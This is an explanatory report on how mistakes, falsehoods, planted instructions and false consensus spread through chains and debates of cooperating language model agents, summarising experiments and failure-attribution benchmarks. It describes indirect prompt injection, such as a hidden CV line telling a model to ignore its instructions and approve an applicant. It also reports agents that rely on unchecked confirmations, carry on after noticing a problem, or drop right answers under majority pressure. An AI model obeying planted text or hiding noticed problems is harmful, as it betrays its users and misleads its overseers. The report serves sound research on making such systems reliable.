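# How errors and deception spread through chains of cooperating language model agents

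## What passes between agents, and when has an error spread?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that read one another's output while they work on a task or act in a shared environment. Companies build such systems to split up large jobs. For example, one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it. Mistakes can spread from one agent to the next. If the plan contains a false claim, the second agent may write code that relies on it, and the reviewer may correct the claim, leave it alone or build on it further. Lies, hostile instructions and mere agreement can spread in the same way.

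Each agent is built on a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. On its own, a model only produces text. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe how scaffolding, a layer of ordinary software, turns the model into an agent. The scaffolding carries out the actions the model writes down, feeds the results back, connects it to tools such as a web browser and usually keeps some notes. The model then runs in a loop, in which it writes a plan, takes an action, receives the outcome and writes again.

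An agent's context is all the text its model can read when it writes its next output. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent), the user's request, the results of earlier actions and anything other agents have sent. Clearing the context erases its contents, so many agents also have persistent memory, files or notes that they read again later. One agent affects another by changing what enters the other's context.

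Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's programming agent, describes several ways that information passes between agents. A lead agent starts several teammates, each with its own context. A teammate begins with the project's standing instruction file and a written brief from the lead. After that, messages from other agents arrive in its mailbox, which is a file on disk. A shared task list records which jobs are pending, under way or complete. When a teammate stops, its final answer goes to the lead automatically. The agents also work on the same project files.

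An error can travel through any of these channels, but it lasts longer in some than in others. A message reaches one recipient, while a wrong line in the project's instruction file reaches every agent that starts work afterwards, even a week later. A brief can also leave out important context, because the teammate who receives it doesn't see the lead's conversation with the user. If the user wrote "version 2, I think, but check" and the lead writes only "version 2" in the brief, the teammate won't know that the user was unsure.

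### Instructions, data and guesses in one stream

In an ordinary database, a programmer can mark a customer's input as data, and the database will then never execute it as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee because it only predicts the next token from the tokens before it, as David C explained for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will read. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

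*ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different model design, traces the difficulty to the model's first step. A conventional model converts each token into a list of numbers, which is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a quoted document. The model has to infer the difference from the surrounding text, and earlier tests cited in the paper found no model that did so reliably. Developers put labels around text to mark whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model itself, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label.

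*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, states that an agent should treat whatever its subordinate agents send back as information, and should not treat instructions inside it as commands. Claude Code supports this rule in software. It labels a message from another agent as coming from another Claude session and not from the user, and in one operating mode a separate classifier treats relayed claims of user approval as untrusted. These measures should make confusion less likely, but the model itself has no built-in boundary between information and commands.

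The rule is also asymmetric, because the directing agent takes the place of the user or operator for its subordinates, so what it sends them counts as instruction. The directing agent can therefore receive a mistake as information and pass it on as an instruction.

It is similarly hard to tell facts from guesses. "The current release is version 1" reads the same whether the writer looked it up a minute ago or produced it from training data two years old. Unless the writer adds where the claim came from, the next agent can judge it by little except its wording. Reid and colleagues judge that the next agent typically accepts such a claim as a premise and skips the sanity check that a human colleague might make. This is an expert description from mid-2025, not a measured rate, so experiments have to establish how often it holds.

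### Who reads whom

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents read which other agents' output. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) configured six common multi-agent software frameworks and sorted them into three basic topologies.

| Topology | Who reads whose output | Frameworks | What a reviewing agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Later agents read what earlier ones produced; nothing flows back | LangChain, MetaGPT | Plans, designs and code from earlier stages |
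| Star | Workers exchange messages with a hub, mostly not with one another | CrewAI, LangGraph | Work that the hub sends its way |
| Mesh | Everyone reads everything | AutoGen, CAMEL | The whole shared conversation |

The topology determines which agents can correct a mistake. A reviewer at the end of a chain can reject the code but cannot query the planner. In a star, the reviewer checks only what the hub forwards, so a mistake in the hub's own summary may never be reviewed. In a mesh, any agent can object to another's mistake or copy it. Products often mix these patterns. In a Claude Code team, for example, the lead coordinates like a hub, but its teammates can message each other directly.

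Debate is a schedule that designers can run on a mesh. Several agents answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again for one or more rounds, until a vote or a final agent settles the result. For software faults with no obvious cause, Anthropic suggests a version in which five teammates each pursue a different explanation and try to disprove the others'. Its reasoning is that a lone investigator tends to stop at the first plausible explanation. The format helps when agents change their answers because of an argument, but an agent may also change its answer because four others disagree with it.

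### Four kinds of content that spread

Reid and colleagues give an invented example of an honest mistake in a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery, though its own arithmetic is correct.

A deliberate falsehood may match a mistake word for word, but its source is different. It could come from an outsider who edits a document or an agent with a reason to mislead. Whoever introduces the falsehood can choose wording and timing to help it survive, and can repeat it after a correction.

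A planted instruction or goal, like the hidden line in the CV, is meant to get the reader to do something. It need not contain any false statements, so a fact-checker may find nothing wrong with it.

Agreement can also spread. An agent may endorse an answer because others have endorsed it, and the next agent then sees one more endorsement. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. It is hard to deal with because agreement is often good evidence. Five agents who worked separately and reached the same answer deserve more confidence than one. If four of them had already read the first one's answer, the same count is much weaker evidence.

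In practice the kinds overlap. Agents might follow a planted instruction to repeat a falsehood, and the falsehood could then persist because they agree with one another, after someone has deleted the instruction.

### Adoption, coverage and false consensus

Deciding whether an error has spread requires a counting rule. Xie and colleagues start with a single claim that is small enough to check by itself and wrong by the task's standard. A factuality error contradicts the world or, in practice, the task's reference for it, such as an answer key or a verified tool result. A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond the evidence supplied to the agent. This category applies only if the task requires the agent to work from that evidence or the agent cites it as the basis for the claim.

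A claim can be a faithfulness error, a factuality error, or both. An agent that reports "the log shows a disk failure" when the log contains no sign of one has made a faithfulness error, even if the disk did fail. An agent can also pass on a factuality error while staying faithful to its evidence, because that evidence includes messages from other agents, which may be false.

On this definition, an agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim, logically implies it, or relies on it without stating it. Xie and colleagues test for unstated reliance by asking whether the agent's conclusion or action would still stand if the claim were missing from its context or reversed. An agent that only sees the claim, or quotes it in order to reject it, has not adopted it.

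Coverage is adoption averaged over the system. If s₁(t) is the probability that agent 1 has adopted the claim at round t, and so on for n agents, then coverage is

S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)) / n.

Experimenters estimate coverage by running tasks many times; in a single run, it is the share of agents that have adopted the claim. The system has reached false consensus when coverage rises above a threshold and stays there for a set number of consecutive rounds. The second condition distinguishes a lasting error from a brief one. Experimenters choose both numbers, so two studies may mean different things by false consensus. Xie and colleagues also concede that a yes-or-no count of adoption can miss partial cases, such as an agent that loosens a constraint without dropping it.

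### One outdated package, three agents

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chain of three agents for a small program that adds up monthly sales from a spreadsheet. The planner specifies version 1 of a package for reading spreadsheets and describes it as the current release, which it was when the model's training data ended. The package's maintainers have since released version 2 and stopped fixing security holes in version 1.

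The coder installs version 1 and writes the program around its functions, but never states that version 1 is current. The reviewer compares the code with the plan, runs the tests, finds that the totals are correct and approves the program without checking whether version 1 is current.

Only the planner stated the false claim. The coder and the reviewer relied on it without repeating it, because the coder's choice of package and the reviewer's approval would both lose their justification if the claim were reversed. Coverage therefore rose from one third to two thirds to the whole system. A search of the agents' outputs for the false sentence would find it exactly once and put coverage at one third.

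The planner made a factuality error. If the shopkeeper had attached a note saying that the business now uses version 2, the planner's error would also have been a faithfulness error. The coder was faithful throughout, since its only evidence was the plan.

If the reviewer now looks up the package and writes that the plan wrongly calls version 1 current and that the coder should switch to version 2, the claim appears in two outputs instead of one, but coverage stops at two thirds. It stops there because the reviewer checked the premise. Assigning an agent the role of reviewer does not guarantee such a check, and in experiments by Xie and colleagues, doing so did not reliably stop a planted error.

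### What the final answer hides

A tester who checks only the sales totals would find no error in the first version of that program. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, criticizes research on agent pipelines for often scoring only the final output. Barrak instead compares the answer at every stage with the correct one. In the pipeline, a planner, an executor and a critic answer multiple-choice questions in turn. A later stage "repairs" when it turns a wrong answer into a right one and "harms" when it does the reverse.

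When a planner, an executor and a critic handle a question in turn, and each stage is either right or wrong, there are eight possible histories. Four end in a correct answer: no stage made a mistake; the executor corrected the planner's mistake; the executor passed on the planner's mistake and the critic corrected it; or the executor introduced a mistake and the critic corrected it. Final-answer accuracy does not distinguish between these four.

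Barrak's own results show how much this can conceal. In tests of now-superseded models on 127 programming questions, a pipeline with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles got 126 right. So did one with OpenAI's GPT-4o as planner, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as executor and Gemini as critic. Working alone, Gemini had answered 126 correctly and GPT-4o only 88. If GPT-4o did about as well when planning, the mixed pipeline began with about 39 wrong answers and corrected nearly all of them, while the all-Gemini pipeline had almost nothing to correct.

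Even a stage-by-stage score doesn't show how a mistake was repaired. The critic may have caught the planner's mistake, or it may have ignored the planner and solved the question afresh. The difference doesn't affect the current answer, but it matters in a longer chain, because an ignored mistake stays in the shared record without a warning and the next agent may rely on it.

The other gap arises when two stages give the same wrong answer. The executor may have adopted the planner's mistake or made the same one independently, since language models tend to be wrong on the same questions. To distinguish these cases, researchers plant a false claim, called a seed, that the agents would be unlikely to produce unprompted, and track where it appears. Xie and colleagues used a plausible but out-of-date notice that a data source had moved.

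## What happens to an honest mistake in a chain of agents?

In the shopkeeper's chain, the next two agents did not correct the planner's mistake about version 1. A more careful reviewer would have looked up the package. Over many tasks, the share of finished work that is wrong depends on how often each step introduces errors into correct work and how often it fixes work that is wrong.

### Rates of error and repair

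Let g be the chance that a step spoils correct work, and c the chance that it repairs wrong work. If e(k) is the probability that the work is wrong after k steps, then

e(k + 1) = e(k)(1 − c) + (1 − e(k))g.

The term e(k)(1 − c) is the share of work that was already wrong and stayed wrong, and (1 − e(k))g is the share that became wrong at this step. Suppose a chain starts from a correct request and each step introduces errors into 5% of the correct work it receives, so g = 0.05. The share of wrong outputs then grows as follows.

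| Steps | No repair | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 33% | 14% |

If agents don't repair errors, nearly every output of a long enough chain is wrong, and very reliable steps only delay this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right falls below one half at 69 steps. If agents do repair errors, the error rate levels off when steps repair as much work as they spoil. That rate is g/(g + c), where g is the chance that a step spoils correct work and c is the chance that it repairs wrong work. For example, if g is 5%, the error rate levels off at one third even when agents miss nine errors in ten.

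The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so either halving g or doubling c lowers it from 33% to 20%. In a short chain, preventing errors still helps more. After ten steps, halving g leaves about 15% of outputs wrong, while doubling c leaves about 19%.

The formula gives every mistake the same chance of repair, which is unrealistic. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses two repair rates for agents that call software tools. A malformed command produces an error message that the agent can respond to, but a well-formed command with the wrong content runs silently. If half of the new mistakes were silent and never repaired, the share of spoiled outputs would have no ceiling below 100%. Silent mistakes alone would spoil about 22% of outputs after ten steps and 72% after fifty, however quickly the agents fixed the others.

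Steps also depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in tests of a coding agent running GPT-4, now an old model, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. Part of that gap must come from hard files, where any edit is likely to fail. But even with the model and task held constant, the paper reports that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the usual path if the previous call had strayed.

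One likely cause is that models imitate the text in their context, including their own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and found that models could sustain simple lookups and running sums for longer when they saw only their most recent turns. Larger models were no less prone to it, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, according to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). Other people's errors can have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the context of seven open-weight models, either from the user or in the model's own earlier turns. On a hard science test, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

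So g is probably higher for an agent that has just read a mistake than for one that hasn't. Whether chains make things better or worse overall depends on how much repair their agents do.

### Chains that shrink errors and chains that keep them

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucinations, which are fluent claims that are false or unsupported, in 500 chains of agents. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The agents wrote about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored every claim from 0 to 1, using a set of reference facts and a language model as judge. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claim scores.

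They tracked the relative change in hallucination score at each handover, the total change from the first agent to the last, and an amplification factor, which is the last agent's score divided by the first's. A factor above one means the chain made hallucination worse.

Hallucination decreased more with three agents than with two. The average hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 with two agents (a factor of 0.84) and from 0.422 to 0.272 with three (a factor of 0.64). When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as hallucinations that survived unchanged, and 7% as having got worse.

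Agents also deleted 11% of claims outright, and another 4% were true claims that an agent distorted or removed. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. An answer can therefore get a better hallucination score partly because it makes fewer claims.

The headline figures also mix the effect of the chain with the effect of the models. GPT-5.3's overall average equals the average of all the first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals that of the third agents. GPT-5.3 therefore almost certainly always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than the other models, the score would fall at the end of the chain even if no agent corrected an error.

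Jamshidi and colleagues also ran a smaller test with the three models in all six orders, which helps separate the effect of the chain from the effect of the choice of model. Final hallucination scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338, and the two lowest came from orders that ended with LLaMA, so the choice of final model matters. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with 0.418 when it went first in the main runs. With the model held constant, the chain seems to have reduced hallucination by about a fifth, compared with about a third in the headline result.

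Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain in which errors are harder to correct. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer produces a report from the results, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only its predecessor's text. The experimenters altered 346 figures immediately after the researcher's stage. In a version running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report.

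The errors also changed form. In one example, a false figure for Boeing's costs became an 8.3% increase in the analyst's calculation and then a sentence about supply chain trouble in the report. The reviewer had no filings to check the sentence against, and it was consistent with the rest of the report. In a separate version of the chain, a GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious figures without seeing the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. Singh and Pawar interpret this drop as a sign that errors become harder to detect, but part of it may have occurred because the writer left out some false figures, so the judge couldn't flag them.

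One obvious difference between the two chains, among many, is that Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could all read the original question and answer it from their own knowledge. Bu, Peng and colleagues tested that difference by itself in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026). Their chain solved 120 arithmetic word problems in four stages, extracting the quantities, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. They planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output, then varied how many of the later stages could read the original problem.

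With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model, the faulty chain got about 21% of problems right when none of the three later stages was given the problem and 60% when all three were. Most of the gain came from giving it to the first agent after the fault. Including the problem also raised accuracy with three other small models. To check whether the added text alone explained the gain, the researchers replaced the problem's words with blanks, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. The repair rate c therefore depends heavily on what an agent is given. Bu and colleagues use "re-derivability" to mean that an agent has the material it needs to rebuild the correct answer.

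Even with access to the problem, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B seem to have followed the faulty message to some extent. When the experimenters replaced it with an uninformative line, Phi-4 did better by 21 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 13. The two Qwen models showed no clear difference.

Splitting the work lowered accuracy even without a planted fault. One direct call to Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the problems, while the four-stage chain with restricted access solved 57%. A direct call also did better with two of the other three models, and a shorter three-stage chain only matched it. These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, and one agent could handle the problems alone. A chain is more useful when the job is too large for one context, but then no later agent may be able to rederive the whole answer.

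### Predicting a system's response from its parts

If repair depends on each agent and on what it sees, a designer might be able to work out how the whole system would respond to an error by measuring the agents one at a time. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

REPA starts with pairs of runs in which the same system answers the same question with the same settings, once normally and once with a planted error. The normal run doesn't have to be correct, because it is only a baseline. For each agent, a separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much the agent's input and output differ between them, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

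REPA uses these pairs to estimate how changes in the shared task text and in other agents' messages alter what each agent reads, and how changes in what it reads alter what it writes. Separate estimates help distinguish an agent that writes nonsense because it received nonsense from one that handled good material badly.

Prediction then follows the order of the workflow. Take an invented case with one type of error, in which a planted mistake changes the planner's input by 0.5. The planner's output changes by 80% as much as its input, the coder's input by 90% as much as the planner's output, and the coder's output by half as much as its input. The predicted change in the coder's output is

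0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18.

If the error can reach an agent by several routes, their contributions add up. With four types of error, each multiplier becomes a small table, so a factual error upstream can predict an irrelevant answer downstream. REPA treats each round of a feedback loop as a new step. After the first measurement it uses only its own predictions, so it doesn't need the later agents' outputs.

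Yu and colleagues tested this on six workflows: sequential, parallel voting, debate, hierarchical, feedback over a fixed number of rounds, and mesh. They used three Qwen models, and their main tests used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from seven knowledge domains and three existing question sets.

REPA was good at predicting which conditions would disturb the final output most. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted one and ignores everything in between. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. A designer could use REPA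 to find a system's weak points, but not to forecast how much damage an error would do.

Another reason for caution about the correlation is that the model that scored the differences in these prediction tests also received notes on the planted error. It was instructed not to treat the notes as evidence, but they may still partly account for its scores. The results also cover only one family of models and fixed workflows.

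When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the task text that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Most of these workflows apparently tolerated one misinformed agent, but when the error was in the shared text, no agent had a correct version to compare it with.

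REPA can also pick out an agent that would benefit from help. Giving retrieved documents to that one agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. The comparison was with no retrieval at all, on questions without a planted error, so much of the gain comes from having documents, whichever agent gets them. Giving the same documents to different agents is a stricter test of REPA's choice. Giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow instead used more tokens and gave lower accuracy with all three models. Giving them to every agent used well over 50% more tokens than giving them only to the agent REPA picked. Accuracy was about the same with two models but clearly higher with the third, Qwen2.5-14B.

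### Failures that begin at a handover

Researchers plant errors to see how a system reacts to a known fault, and read the logs of failed runs to learn which faults arise unprompted. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 such logs closely and derived 14 types of failure, then labelled more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification.

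Most failures at handovers belong to the second group. An agent withholds information that the next one needs, ignores what another agent has told it, doesn't ask when a request is unclear, or restarts a conversation and loses track of what came before. Losing the conversation history has the same effect, although it falls under system design in the taxonomy. Weak verification occurs when work reaches a checker. The shopkeeper's reviewer ran the tests but never checked the version, which would count as incomplete verification.

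Later work found gaps in the original study, whose frameworks mostly ran agents under one coordinator in one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep private information and work for different people. Some of the failures it describes are sharper versions of those in the original study, such as an agent relying on another's confirmation without checking it. In another failure, an agent notices a problem and then carries on as if it hadn't.

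Handovers account for only some failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 63% fell into types that the 2025 taxonomy lacks. Developers tend to report software that breaks, so this sample probably contains more installation and integration faults than mistaken claims. The 2025 taxonomy covers coordination between agents in more detail.

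### Tracing a failure to its step

A label such as "incomplete verification" describes a failure but doesn't identify the step to fix. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether that step can be found. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, and experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

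Under that definition, the planner is at fault in the shopkeeper's chain, since a correct version number at the start would have prevented everything that followed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it. If the shopkeeper's system had told the reviewer to check package versions, the reviewer would be at fault. The choice of rule affects whether a developer next looks at the planner's knowledge or the reviewer's instructions.

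Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, records what each agent read and wrote in 220 failed runs. Most of the Who&When logs contain only what agents wrote, and by Chen and colleagues' count at least 21% of them don't allow a reliable verdict.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a tool that traces an error through the log. It starts at the final failure and works backward through the information each step used. It then works forward, marking where a deviation entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. The tool also searches separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Finally, a language model judges, for each of up to four suspected steps, whether fixing that step would have prevented the failure.

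| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Agent that reads outputs only | 54% | 17% |
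| TraceElephant | Agent that reads full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Agent that can also rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The tool's accuracy depends heavily on following the error. When Liao and colleagues removed that part and kept only the search for loops, the tool found the right step in 1.7% of the hand-built cases. Even the full tool named the wrong step at least half the time. It did best with GPT-4o, an older model, and worse with three newer open-weight models. The TraceElephant figures in the table are also somewhat high because the investigating agent had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the agent that read full logs found the right step in 26.1% of cases.

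REPA did better on an easier problem. Yu and colleagues switched off one agent's contribution and gave REPA a run of the same question with no agent switched off, which a developer investigating a real failure usually lacks. REPA identified the agent in 77% of tests, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. Speed is less of an obstacle, because *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps without generating text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

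Some of the remaining error may come from the answer key. When Chen and colleagues' experts independently identified the responsible step, their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such disagreement can be reasonable, because experts differ on how the agents should have tackled the task. Its benchmark therefore keeps several experts' verdicts on the same run, with their reasons.

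## Why do agents that discuss a question settle on wrong answers?

Each agent in a debate gets a chance to correct mistakes in every round, while most agents in a chain get only one. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with three copies of a ChatGPT model. On arithmetic, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and a debate 82%. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the gap between voting and debate was within the margin of error. In some debates, all three agents began with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have produced.

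Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Much of the later research is about how often agents agree when they shouldn't.

### What a round of discussion has to achieve

Suppose a share q of the agents hold the right answer. During a round, each wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability r, and each right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability w. As with repair and spoiling in a chain, the share of right agents rises only if

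(1 − q)r > qw.

The condition gets stricter as agents get better, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose. If half the agents are right, r only has to exceed w. If 70% are right, r must be more than 2.3 times w, and if 90% are right, more than nine times. Suppose seven of ten agents are right. If each wrong agent has a 20% chance of correcting itself and each right agent has a 10% chance of going wrong, the round gains 0.6 right answers on average and loses 0.7.

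### Why a vote does most of the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that in ordinary debate the gains and losses cancel out. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has weight 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It reads five answers, its own and four from identical agents, and adds them to its weights. On average, 3.5 of the answers will be right and 1.5 wrong, so its new chance of being right averages (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 70%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

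A group can still settle on a wrong answer because of an unlucky first round. If four of the five answers happen to be wrong, the agent's chance of being right falls to 8/15, or 53%, and it becomes more likely to give the others a wrong answer in the next round. In the model, groups with lucky first rounds balance out the unlucky ones.

Voting improves on the accuracy of the average agent. If five agents answer a two-option question independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they instead talk until all five agree, and the average agent is still right 70% of the time, then the group is right only 70% of the time too. Discussion can therefore make a group less accurate without making its average member less accurate.

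Voting can also fail because it amplifies whichever answer is most common, even if that answer is wrong. If each agent is right 30% of the time, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time.

Choi and colleagues compared voting with nine versions of debate on seven sets of questions, with five agents in each group. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72% accuracy, the best version of debate 74% and a plain vote 77%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Debates in which every agent read all the others' responses became slightly less accurate with more rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) likewise found that extra rounds before a vote slightly lowered accuracy on a set of reasoning questions.

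Debate sometimes beat voting by a few points on individual question sets, but it did much worse on arithmetic. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and voting was right 99% of the time, but a five-round debate was right only 67% of the time. A debate that favored neither right nor wrong answers should have ended no lower than about 81%, so the agents here seem to have led one another away from right answers.

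### When discussion is not neutral

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent it listens to. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail in mixed groups. Even then, Choi and colleagues show that a suitable average over the whole group stays constant.

The model's other assumption, that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, matters more. Accuracy should rise over the rounds if good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones do, and fall if bad arguments stated confidently are more persuasive.

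*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the neutral theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, which shows that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a right answer. Hu's theorem assumes that a correct response makes the other agents more likely to be right in the next round. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good answer.

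Designers can try to give agents that ability. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy tends to rise if agents weight one another's answers by stated confidence, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar result for agents whose training has made them better at criticising what they read. Choi and colleagues tried simpler rules, such as having an agent keep its answer whenever it matched the majority. With Qwen, the best of these raised debate's average accuracy to about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

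There is direct evidence that models can, to some extent, tell good reasoning from bad. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used debates whose first answers included both a right one and a wrong one. They took the reasoning of one agent that was right and one that was wrong, removed every stated answer, matched the two texts in length, and showed them to another agent. Across two small models and two question sets, the odds of the right answer were on average at least seven times higher with the right agent's reasoning than with the wrong agent's. Whether this response to content is enough for a group to settle on the right answer depends on how strongly agents also respond to the number of agents on each side.

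### Right answers lost in debate

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents debate common-sense questions, exam questions and grade-school maths problems for two rounds. The groups were ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wynn and colleagues compared each group's final vote with a vote on its first answers, so any difference arose after those answers.

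Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On common-sense questions it fell for all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on exam questions in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. On maths questions, accuracy rose for six of the ten groups. Many of the changes are small for samples of 100 questions, even with five repetitions, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

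When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent in the group held it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also found that in logical reasoning tasks, pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct errors on their own.

Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would receive a payoff for every correct answer and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases there were more of them. They borrowed the idea from political science, where survey respondents show less partisan bias if they earn money for correct answers. Such an incentive might have helped if the agents were switching to please one another.

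The failure is hard to interpret. A sentence in a prompt may be too weak to overcome a habit learned in training. An agent may also switch because it takes the others' answers as evidence. In that case it was already trying to be correct, so the payoff gives it no reason to act differently. The ordinary debate prompt may also have encouraged switching, because it asked for an "updated answer" that used the other agents' reasoning as advice.

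### Second thoughts without company

Debate makes an agent answer the question again, and it may change its answer even without hearing from other agents. To separate this effect from the influence of peers, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds under three conditions, each ending in a vote. In debate, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In isolated self-correction, it got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened its context without adding relevant information.

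| Model and task | Right to wrong in debate | Wrong to right in debate | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard maths | 6.9% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard maths | 10.9% | 8.0% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard maths | 70.0% | 10.7% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exams | 12.9% | 18.9% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
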